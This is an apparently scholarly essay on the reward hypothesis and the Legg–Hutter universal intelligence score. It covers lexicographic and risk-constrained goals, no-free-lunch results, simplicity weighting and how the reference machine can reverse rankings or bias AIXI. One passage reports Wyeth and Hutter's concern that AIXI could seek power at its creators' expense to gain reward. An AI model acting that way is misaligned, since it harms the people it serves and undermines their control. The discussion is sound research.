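Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals satisfy the hypothesis. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several finite histories some probability. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they added the last one in this table:

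| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two gambles are comparable, though they may be equally good | Serving justice and mercy, with no way to rank one against the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible at a risk of no more than 1% |
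| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety before any amount of money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Coming home by a different route |

A goal meets all five conditions exactly when a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they guarantee a utility function u, which gives each history a number so that better gambles have higher averages. The reward for each step is then the change in utility:

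r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

Adding up these rewards cancels everything except the starting and final utilities. Bowling and colleagues warn that calculating such a reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a real agent or observer may not have. Legg and Hutter's environments can have unlimited memory, so this requirement doesn't affect them.

Legg and Hutter's 2007 rules ban negative rewards, so the recipe needs a small adjustment. If the goal is to keep a vase intact for ten days, the recipe might give a reward of 1 at the start and −1 when the vase breaks. The same goal fits the 2007 rules if the environment gives a reward of 1 on the tenth day for an intact vase. More generally, the environment can give rewards only for increases in the lowest utility still possible. This works for any computable utility between 0 and 1 that is continuous,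 meaning that a long enough stretch of history always determines the utility to within any chosen margin.

Rewards can depend only on what happens. Someone might want to be a person who would keep a promise under torture, even if nobody will ever torture them. Since the torture never happens, a policy that would keep the promise and one that would break it produce the same histories and earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption. They also assume that preferring one policy to another means always preferring its outcomes from some point in time onward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this one natural choice among several. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects more broadly that the reward hypothesis excludes values that are incomparable or have no common scale.

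### Safety before money

Suppose a worker's first priority is to avoid any deaths, and the second is to earn money. The worker compares two plans by the risk of a death and considers the pay only if the risks are equal. Such goals are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing the second letters only when the first letters match.

A reward function could give w if nobody dies and up to 1 − w for money. A safe plan that earns no money has value w. A plan that earns the full 1 − w for money but carries a risk ε of a death has value w(1 − ε) + (1 − w). The risky plan has the higher value whenever ε is below (1 − w)/w.

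| Reward for avoiding a death (w) | Reward for full pay (1 − w) | The risky plan wins if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 in 999 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1 in 999,999 |

The worker would refuse the risky plan in every case. Raising w lowers the threshold but removes it only when w is 1, and then money has no weight.

More elaborate rewards don't help. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that any outcome this bad violates continuity. For example, a gamble between a safe, well-paid outcome and a death is worse than a safe, badly paid outcome if it carries any chance of death, and better if it carries none. No probability of death makes the two equally good. But an expected sum of rewards changes smoothly with that probability, so it would have to pass through a point where the two were equal.

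Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that violate continuity but meet the other three conditions still have a utility made up of several numbers compared in order. For the worker, Shakerinava and colleagues need only two numbers: the probability that nobody dies, and the expected utility of the money if nobody dies.

They also concede that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment. If any two plans either carry the same risk or differ in risk by at least 1 in 1,000, setting w to 0.9991 ranks them correctly. This applies to many of Legg and Hutter's environments, because each has fixed dynamics. But an agent may choose at random. With this reward, a policy that takes a safe, well-paid job but chooses certain death one time in a billion would outscore a policy that always takes a safe, badly paid job. The reward can therefore pick out the best policy and still rank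 the others wrongly, which matters because the score depends on the whole ranking.

This exclusion matters more if many real goals are lexicographic, but Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that goals with no trade-offs may be less common in practice. A person who took the worker's goal literally could hardly drive to work, because driving puts other people at more risk than staying at home does.

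In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) makes a broader argument, aimed partly at Legg and Hutter. A robot surgeon might be able to make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, yet all significantly better than killing the patient. Real numbers can't represent this. For example, if "significantly" means by at least 0.01, a scale from 0 to 1 has room for only 100 such steps.

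Alexander also explains why a very large reward can't always replace an infinite one. Suppose a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, etc. presses and nothing on the others. If the infinite reward is replaced with a million, the red button gives more after press 1,048,576, because the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away. Doubling the million each time would fix this, but Alexander replies that this amounts to building the right answer into the reward. Alexander recommends using rewards from a richer number system, or training on comparisons between actions instead of numerical rewards.

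Alexander's conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning probably won't produce artificial general intelligence doesn't follow, because an agent trained with ordinary rewards might still understand a task with infinite rewards. The argument does identify tasks that the Legg–Hutter score leaves out. It may also affect the score itself, because if there were an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, their scores would have to bunch together, since no score exceeds 1.

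### Attitudes to risk

A reward function can represent ordinary caution about money. If someone values n coins at √n, the first coin earns a reward of 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. This person prefers one coin for certain to an even chance of two or none, because the gamble's average reward is only 0.71. The AI researcher David Silver and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse goals, along with weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on one number. Silver and colleagues are right about goals like this one, but not about every attitude to risk.

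Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is a high average total with little variation, measured as the average minus four times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, with no variance, so it scores 1. The agent should therefore choose 0 after receiving 1.

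A reward that depends on history can produce this policy if it is given only for a total of exactly 1. But no reward can represent the goal's whole ranking. Under this goal, 2 coins for certain is better than 1 for certain, which is better than a fair toss between 1 and 2. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers averaged, so no expected sum of rewards can match this ranking. Excluding this goal matters little, because an agent with this goal would refuse a chance to gain an extra coin without risking anything.

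Limits on risk are more useful goals, but rewards can't always represent them either. Suppose a firm wants to earn as much as it can with at most a 1% chance of an accident. Project X earns 10 with a 2% risk and project Y earns 1 with no risk, so the firm must prefer Y. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the chosen project goes ahead. X then earns 5 on average with a 1% risk, which is allowed, while Y earns 0.5. The firm therefore prefers X, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

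Some newer methods optimise the whole distribution of total reward instead of its average. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) widens the range of objectives these methods can handle by keeping track of the reward received so far. A version of the Legg–Hutter score could include such goals, but it would have to replace the expected sum in the definition of value.

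### Goals without a time limit

The cap on total reward excludes some goals that the reward hypothesis allows. Suppose someone wants a lamp to be on every day forever, and cares equally about every day. If each lit day gives a reward of 0.001, the total reaches the cap of 1 after 1,000 days, and no reward is left for later days. To reward every lit day without exceeding the cap, the daily rewards must shrink towards zero, so they can't represent caring equally about every day.

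Now suppose that only the long-run share of lit days matters. All histories that end in permanent darkness are then equally bad. A reward function for this goal therefore can't give extra reward for lit days at any point, because the agent would keep that reward even if the lamp then stayed off for ever. But the total includes only rewards received at some point, so it would be no higher if the lamp were always on.

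Bowling and colleagues do not impose such a cap. They compare the running totals of two policies and prefer the one whose total eventually stays ahead. This handles long-run goals, but it only ranks policies within one environment, whereas the Legg–Hutter score adds up values from different environments and so needs each value to be finite. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, suggests removing the cap because it doesn't reflect reality, and a commenter replies that this might require comparing infinities.

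### A separate goal system

Legg and Hutter conceded that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but made it part of the environment for simplicity. This doesn't affect an agent's value in any given task, because the agent exchanges the same signals either way. It also allows goals that depend on things the agent can't see. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals based on the agent's own observations from those of a designer, who may observe more. For example, a supervisor with a camera under the sofa could base a cleaning robot's reward on dust that the robot can't detect. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the camera and the supervisor are part of the environment.

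A separate goal system could change the weights, however. If a world contains a lock with a random 1,000-bit code, and the goal is to enter that code, a single program specifying both the world and the goal needs to contain the code only once. Measuring the complexity of the world's dynamics and the goal separately would count the code twice and reduce the task's weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

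### AIXI with a utility function

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. The environment then needs to send only observations, and the agent calculates the utility itself. Wyeth and Hutter make this change partly for safety, because AIXI could seek power at its creators' expense to get more reward, and they want a design in which users can specify the goal. Their version also includes earlier proposals such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which seek surprising observations.

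Requiring the utility function to be continuous guarantees that a best policy exists. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in round t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing one round later always earns more, but never pressing earns nothing. This task satisfies Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, so their class of environments includes some with no best policy. The usual proof that AIXI exists relies on discounting, so it doesn't automatically carry over to their 2007 definition. Policies can still score arbitrarily close to the upper limit.

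A utility function for whole histories also has to handle hypotheses that stop making predictions. If this is interpreted as the agent's death, someone must assign a utility to the shortened history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation. They propose that the hypothesis may just not specify what comes next, and that the agent could then assume the worst continuation.

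The choice can reverse a decision. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive rounds are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

| Meaning of an ending | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |

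The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per round. That adds 2/3 to the value of action 2 and makes it the better choice. If 0 is also a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 per round, and both readings give AIXI's standard value.

Assuming the worst lets a program approximate the best achievable value from below, provided that utilities are never negative and a program can approximate the utility function from below. Under the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. The agent itself is still not computable, and the result doesn't directly improve on what Leike and Hutter had proved about nearly optimal versions of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

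### Scoring agents by utility

*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* suggests defining the Legg–Hutter score with utility functions, perhaps averaged with more weight on simple ones, and asks whether this would be equivalent to the original definition. The two would not be equivalent unless the agent were told which utility function applied.

With a single fixed utility function, such as the number of paperclips, the score would measure skill at only one goal. Averaging over many utility functions doesn't fix this if the agent gets no information about which one applies. The average of its expected utilities equals its expected average utility, so the score would still measure success at a single goal, the average of them all. In the lamp tasks, every agent would get the same total from the goals of keeping the lamp on and keeping it off, regardless of what it learned.

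Sending the utility to the agent as rewards restores the original framework, but the timing of the rewards matters. A task that gives a reward of ¼ after each round with the lamp on has the same utility function as one that gives the total reward after the fourth round. The agent can learn the goal from the early rewards in the first task but has to guess it in the second. The Legg–Hutter score treats these as two environments with separate weights, so it depends on both the goal and how quickly the environment reveals it.

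## Why simple tasks count for more

The Legg–Hutter score covers every goal that a capped, computable reward signal can represent, but each extra bit in a task's program halves the task's weight. Equal weights would give every agent the same score, making the measure useless, even though they would seem fairer to the different goals.

### A fair coin for every reward

In a simple two-round game, the agent plays a or b each round and receives a reward of 0 or 1. A reward function for this game is a table with six entries, one for each first action (a, b) and one for each pair of actions (aa, ab, ba, bb). Each entry is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Treating all goals equally means giving all 64 the same weight.

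One agent always plays a. Another, a learner, starts with a, repeats it after a reward and switches to b after getting nothing.

| Agent | Tables that reward round 1 | Tables that reward round 2 | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays a | 32 of 64 | 32 of 64 | ½ |
| Learner | 32 of 64 | 32 of 64 | ½ |

An agent gains nothing by learning here, because the first reward doesn't help it predict the second. Half of the 32 tables that reward the first a also reward a second a, and half of the 32 that don't reward the first a reward a switch to b.

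The same holds for games of any length. The history grows each round, so every reward comes from a table entry the agent has not used before. Whichever action the agent chooses, exactly half of the tables consistent with the history so far have a 1 in that entry. The next reward is therefore a fair coin toss, and every agent averages ½ per round. If round k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ instead of 1, to keep the total reward within the cap, every agent's value approaches ½ as the game gets longer. An agent could understand the dynamics perfectly and still not know which outcomes are rewarded.

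This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s for several kinds of problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, where an algorithm sees some labelled items and must label the rest. If there are ten possible labels and every assignment of labels is equally likely, any algorithm gets nine-tenths of the unseen items wrong on average, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. Under this assumption, which Lattimore and Hutter consider absurd as a view of the world, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

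### Environments that never repeat a state

In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for a finite version of the Legg–Hutter score. His environments have a fixed number of states, n, and a rule that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. He assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, that all environments with n states have equal weight, and that at most the first n rounds count. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

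The proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The two environments behave identically until the agent reaches that state, and the agent never returns to it. The agent is therefore equally likely to face either version and can't choose its actions to get the higher reward.

The ban on repeated states is essential. In an environment with only one state, the rewards for a and b are each fixed. If each reward is 0 or 1, there are four such environments. Over two rounds, the learner averages a total of 1.25 in them, while the agent that always plays a averages 1. These environments correspond to 4 of the 64 tables, so giving them equal weight is not neutral, because the other 60 tables get no weight.

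Hibbard defends the ban by citing the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe as a whole never returns exactly to an earlier state. People can still learn from experience, because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He suggests using programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, since their outputs often change gradually, as many quantities in the physical world do. The no-free-lunch result later appeared in a journal as *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011).

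### What unequal weights favour

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are not uniform. They allow that a more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though not AIXI's, and say that humans could exceed such a limit only if something in them were uncomputable. But computable agents as a whole have no limit below AIXI's score, because finite tables can come arbitrarily close to it. Such a limit could exist only for agents of a realistic size or speed.

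Unequal weights don't guarantee that some strategies will do better on average than others, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. Suppose exactly one of 100 closed boxes contains a prize, and each box is equally likely to contain it. The weights are far from uniform across all the ways to fill the boxes, because every case with no prize or several gets zero weight. Yet whatever order an agent opens the boxes in, it takes 50.5 boxes on average to find the prize. Weighting by program length makes the order matter, because "the first box" probably has a shorter program than "box 83" and so gets more weight. An agent that opens the easily described boxes first will then do better on average.

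The score can rank agents only because it favours some goals over others. Genewein and colleagues write that simpler reward functions are exponentially more likely in AIXI's prior. In a game of 20 rounds, one reward function might give points for playing "a" every time, and another for following an arbitrary sequence of a's and b's. The program for the second must contain the sequence, which takes about 20 extra bits, so the second function's weight is about a millionth of the first's.

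There are about a million such sequences, and together they count for roughly as much as the simple goal. But the fair-coin argument applies within this group, so all agents score about the same on it, and the differences between their total scores come from goals with more structure. A machine built to follow one arbitrary sequence perfectly gets almost no credit for doing so. Although the definition doesn't specify a goal, it favours agents suited to simple reward functions.

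### The case for Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify giving simple tasks more weight. Many hypotheses usually fit what an agent has observed, and people generally consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest.

Legg and Hutter's first example is a question from an intelligence test: which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, because the numbers are 2k for k = 1, 2, 3, 4. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers, followed by 58. In fact, 2k + c(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4) always starts with 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 10 + 24c, so a suitable c gives any next number. The test still counts only 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter take this as evidence that using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence.

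In Legg and Hutter's second example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a few experiments, any sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no in that round and survive by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck". They conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that a measure of intelligence should reward this on average even if it sometimes ends badly.

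Whether the measure does so depends on the weights. Count each note as 0.05, and compare a player who always says yes with one who says no only in round 13:

| Player | Game without the gun | Game with the gun | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Says no in round 13 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

With equal weights, the second player scores higher. The first player scores higher if the game with the gun has less than a seventh of the other game's weight, and making its program three bits longer than the other game's is enough for that.

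These examples show that anyone who wants to reward agents for using Occam's razor should give simple environments more weight, but not that the razor leads to the truth. A player at the table trusts the pattern partly because few games in the player's experience have involved hidden gunmen.

Lattimore and Hutter offer a more general defence. A learning algorithm needs some bias, and they regard a bias towards simplicity as universal because it favours no type of structured problem over any other. It neglects problems without structure, but they consider those no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. However, which structures count as simple depends on the reference machine, so the bias is not entirely even-handed.

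They also prove that under such a prior, some algorithm makes fewer than half the possible errors on problems with two labels, a result they call "extremely weak". Their proof relies on the problem in which every item has the label 1. This problem keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many items there are, so an algorithm can gain a little by guessing 1 whenever all the examples are 1s.

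Their main theorem is that an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples makes few errors on any problem with a short description, provided the examples are well chosen. Suppose the items are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111, and each string's label is its first digit. If the algorithm sees only the first eight, which are all labelled 0, it will probably settle on "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. With examples chosen by coin tosses, it would very probably find the right rule.

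An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can't count on getting a good selection of data, because its own actions affect what it sees. Lattimore and Hutter limit their theorems to classification, noting that problems with actions are more complicated. A simplicity bias doesn't help an agent that never collects the relevant evidence, as when AIXI fails to try an unknown lever.

### Complexity and difficulty

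Legg and Hutter give complex environments less weight, which may look like a mistake if intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity, as psychologists such as Linda Gottfredson describe it. They answer that a complex environment is not necessarily difficult. For example, an environment with intricate workings could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its program is long, but an agent can solve it perfectly by doing nothing. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex.

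Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including parts that have no effect on reward. Weighting by difficulty would reward agents for expecting tasks to have simple solutions, which is a different principle from Occam's razor.

Irrelevant detail therefore lowers a task's weight. If the lamp task began by showing the agent a patternless picture of 1,000 bits, it would be no harder, but its weight would shrink by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, so all these versions together count for about as much as the original.

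Legg and Hutter's example shows that a complex environment can be easy. A simple environment can be hard only if computing time matters. For example, a short program can multiply two large random primes and reward the agent for finding them, which might take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. But a policy that tries every possible divisor also has a short program. Similarly, in any game with a fixed number of rounds, a policy can contain the environment's program and search every possible course of events for a nearly optimal action. That policy's program only needs to be slightly longer than the environment's. The Legg–Hutter score ignores computing time, so every simple environment of this kind has a solution that is also simple.

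That supports an objection in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), that the easiest problems get the highest weight. To measure groups of agents, the paper favors giving equal weight to each problem in a chosen set. Groups can still get different scores, because whoever chooses the set has excluded most of the unstructured problems.

Hibbard objects that Legg and Hutter apply the razor in the wrong place. The razor is for choosing short answers, but the environments in the score are questions, and longer programs are harder questions that arguably deserve more weight. He concedes that the weights can't keep rising with length when there are infinitely many environments, since their sum has to be finite. They can in his finite version, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of states. But giving long programs more weight has a drawback, because many of them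 are long due to patternless data, and where the rewards depend on such data, the result is close to the fair-coin case.

### How few environments decide the score

According to Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about as much as 12 characters of ordinary text. Almost all environments must exceed this limit, because fewer than 2¹⁰¹ can have programs of 100 bits or less and the class of environments is infinite. Alexander gives no proof that the simpler environments determine almost the entire score.

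Whether this is true depends on how the machine tells where programs end. Suppose every program begins with a header that gives the length of the rest, and every program specifies a different environment. One standard header format takes 13 bits when the rest is 64 to 127 bits long. With this format, programs longer than 100 bits have 1.3% of the total weight. A more compact format, which takes 11 bits for the same lengths, raises their share to 14%.

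Hibbard notes that on every reference machine, finitely many environments determine nearly all of the score. But this is true of any weighting of infinitely many environments in which the weights have a finite sum, so it isn't a fault specific to Legg and Hutter's weighting. Someone who objects to the dominance of short programs has to name other environments that should dominate.

### Whether simple environments are more likely

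The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They argue that the simple and the complex exist side by side in nature, where particles form galaxies and organic molecules form mammals. They also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could give the predictions of every plausible one.

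Parts of this criticism don't apply to the Legg–Hutter definition. Kolmogorov complexity has an exact meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine, though that choice is debatable. AIXI keeps all the hypotheses that fit the evidence rather than settling on one. And a galaxy full of intricate structure may still have a short program, as the digits of pi do.

Legg and Hutter don't answer the central objection, and they invite it by describing the weights as prior probabilities. They could instead present the weights as a choice about which successes to value, without claiming that simple environments are more common. They would then have to explain why success in simple environments matters most.

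Dominitz and Manski themselves quote a defence of the razor that makes no claim that the world is simple. Sterkenburg argued in 2025 that in machine learning a preference for simplicity is justified as a means to an end. This might justify an agent in using the razor, but it doesn't establish how an examiner should weight the tasks.

Dominitz and Manski's own approach wouldn't remove the need for weights either. In decision theory, one first discards every option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then chooses among the rest by some reasonable criterion. The first step rules out no agents when they are compared across all computable environments, since Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Judging agents by their worst result doesn't separate them either, because some environment never gives any reward and so every agent's worst result is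 0.

### Tasks that matter to people

Most computable tasks are of no interest to anyone. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that even humans handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains are short of all three.

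They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They argue that no method is best for every problem, and that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. Neither argument works against a weighted score. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes equal weights, and an agent doesn't have to spread its effort evenly when finitely many environments account for nearly all of the score. They may well be right that no machine we could build would come near the maximum, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

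Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that generality always presupposes a distribution of tasks, which is a better lesson to draw from the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter's weights specify such a distribution. Majumdar also shows that a tiny change in the distribution can make a system fail a definition of general intelligence. This is mainly a problem for definitions with a pass mark. An agent's value in each environment lies between 0 and 1, so its Legg–Hutter score can't change by more than the total change in the weights, although two agents with similar scores could swap ranks.

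The question is then whether the distribution should include environments that nobody will ever face. Alexander compares this to a chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again but whose chess ability still seems relevant to their intelligence. Alexander admits that one could answer either way. The analogy supports counting situations that don't occur, but people care about chess, so the analogy gives little reason to count tasks that would never interest anyone.

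Genewein and colleagues respond that one could restrict the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. The highest-scoring agent would then be the one that plans with a mixture over only the chosen tasks, and its forecasts would have no guarantee in a world outside that class. Someone would also have to predict what will interest people in future, and Genewein and colleagues warn that restricting the class adds strong assumptions. They also mention the milder option of shifting the weights by choosing a different reference machine.

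In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter had suggested another way to shift the weights, by measuring complexity relative to existing knowledge of the world. A program could then consult an encyclopaedia, for example, without the encyclopaedia's length counting towards the task's complexity. If specifying chess took 1,000 bits from scratch but only 30 bits with the encyclopaedia, its weight would rise by a factor of 2⁹⁷⁰. Every computable task would keep a positive weight, but tasks related to human knowledge would count for far more, and an agent without that knowledge would start at a disadvantage.

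## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

Legg and Hutter's definition weights each task by the length of its program on a reference machine, but leaves the choice of machine open. Every machine favours some tasks, though one with a built-in encyclopaedia would do so by design. People usually don't worry about this because, by the invariance theorem, an object's complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant. The theorem is enough for many results about prediction, but two machines can still rank the same agents in opposite orders.

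### Reversing a ranking

In the example with environments A, B and C, swapping the 2-bit and 5-bit programs raised the specialist's score from 0.069 to 0.266 and lowered the generalist's from 0.278 to 0.125. Changing the reference machine can cause this swap, which reverses the ranking even though neither agent has changed.

The invariance theorem holds for the two machines with a constant of 3 bits, but a 3-bit difference in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of 8. In general, if complexities differ by at most c bits, an agent's score on one machine lies between 2⁻ᶜ and 2ᶜ times its score on the other. One agent might gain the full factor while another loses it, so the theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order on both machines only if one scores more than 2²ᶜ times as high as the other. With c = 3, that threshold is 64, and the generalist's original score was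 only four times as high.

As c grows, the lead needed to guarantee a ranking soon becomes larger than any agent can have. One environment gives a reward of 1 straight away, whatever the agent does, so every agent's score is at least that environment's weight. If its program is 20 bits long, no agent can score more than about a million times as high as another. The theorem then guarantees no ranking once c reaches 10 bits, and a translator between two real programming languages is much longer than that.

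According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theorists usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine and treat the choice among machines as largely insignificant. By that standard, "the generalist is more intelligent than the specialist" isn't a result of the theory, because it doesn't hold for every universal machine.

The choice of reference machine matters much less in sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter note that a predictor with a universal prior makes a limited number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate, and that changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. The predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right, so it recovers from a bad start. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and it may be unable to undo them.

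### Building a machine around one environment

A universal machine can be strongly biased toward one output. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, imagines recording a million coin tosses as a string s. On an ordinary machine, the chance that a random program prints s is about 2^−1,000,000. Müller defines a second machine that prints s when its input is 0. If the input is 1 followed by a program, it runs the program as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer on it, but a random program prints s more than half the time.

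Hibbard used the same trick on the Legg–Hutter score. Choose any environment μ and let the program "1" produce it, so that its weight is ½. Let every other working program consist of eleven 0s followed by an ordinary program. All other environments together then weigh at most 1/2,048, and every agent's score satisfies

V(μ, π)/2 ≤ Υ(π) ≤ V(μ, π)/2 + 1/2,048

Adding more 0s makes the margin as small as one likes. Legg and Hutter warned in 2006 that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, and they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. Hibbard's proposition shows that some such limit is needed for the score to measure more than success in one environment.

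If μ is chess, Deep Blue scores nearly ½, close to the highest possible score. If μ is an environment that rewards making paperclips, the paperclip agent also scores near the maximum, even though it ignores the rewards. So the choice of reference machine can introduce a particular goal even though the formula doesn't contain one.

The construction can also reverse the ranking of any two agents that behave differently. Some environment rewards the first agent more, and another rewards the second more. If a machine gives one of these environments half the weight, and little enough to all the others, the agent that does better in that environment scores higher.

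### A machine on which every action is equally good

Leike and Hutter studied how a badly chosen reference machine affects AIXI, an agent that plans using that machine's weights. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, meaning that it cares only about its first m rewards, their indifference prior leaves it no reason to prefer one action to another.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, every program starts with m extra bits, which serve as a key for scrambling the agent's actions. In round k the machine compares the action with the kth bit of the key. It passes a 0 to the rest of the program if they match and a 1 if they differ. With m = 2, the environment receives these actions:

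| Key | If the agent plays 0, 0 | If the agent plays 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 11 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

All four keys are the same length, so they have equal weight. Each column contains the same four sequences, so the environment is equally likely to receive any of them whatever the agent plays. Learning doesn't help either, because every round uses a new bit of the key, just as each reward in the game with 64 reward tables came from an entry the agent hadn't used before. Every policy has the same value in the mixture, so every agent gets the same score, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

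This machine is very artificial. All its programs are longer than m bits, so producing the ties for an agent that lives for a million rounds requires a machine with no program shorter than a million bits. If the agent lives for more than m rounds, the ties can disappear. Leike and Hutter say that the machine should count as unnatural. They add that prediction has a similar weakness, because if the shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. So even for prediction, invariance mainly provides a long-run guarantee.

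### A prior that punishes every experiment

The dogmatic prior doesn't require a finite lifetime. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy π for as long as π's expected reward exceeds some small amount ε.

A universal mixture has to give every environment in the class a positive weight, but that weight can be tiny. The construction can therefore take any universal mixture ξ, shrink all its weights by the same factor and give most of the total weight to one chosen environment.

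Leike and Hutter choose an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Scaled to add up to 1, the weights of ν and ξ are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and continuing to follow it is worth V under ξ. It is also worth V under ν, because the two behave identically along that path. Departing from π is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so

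value of following π = V
value of departing from π ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε

AIXI therefore follows π whenever V is greater than ε. It learns nothing about hell by doing so, because ν and ξ predict the same observations and rewards, so their relative weights never change. In the next round it makes the same comparison.

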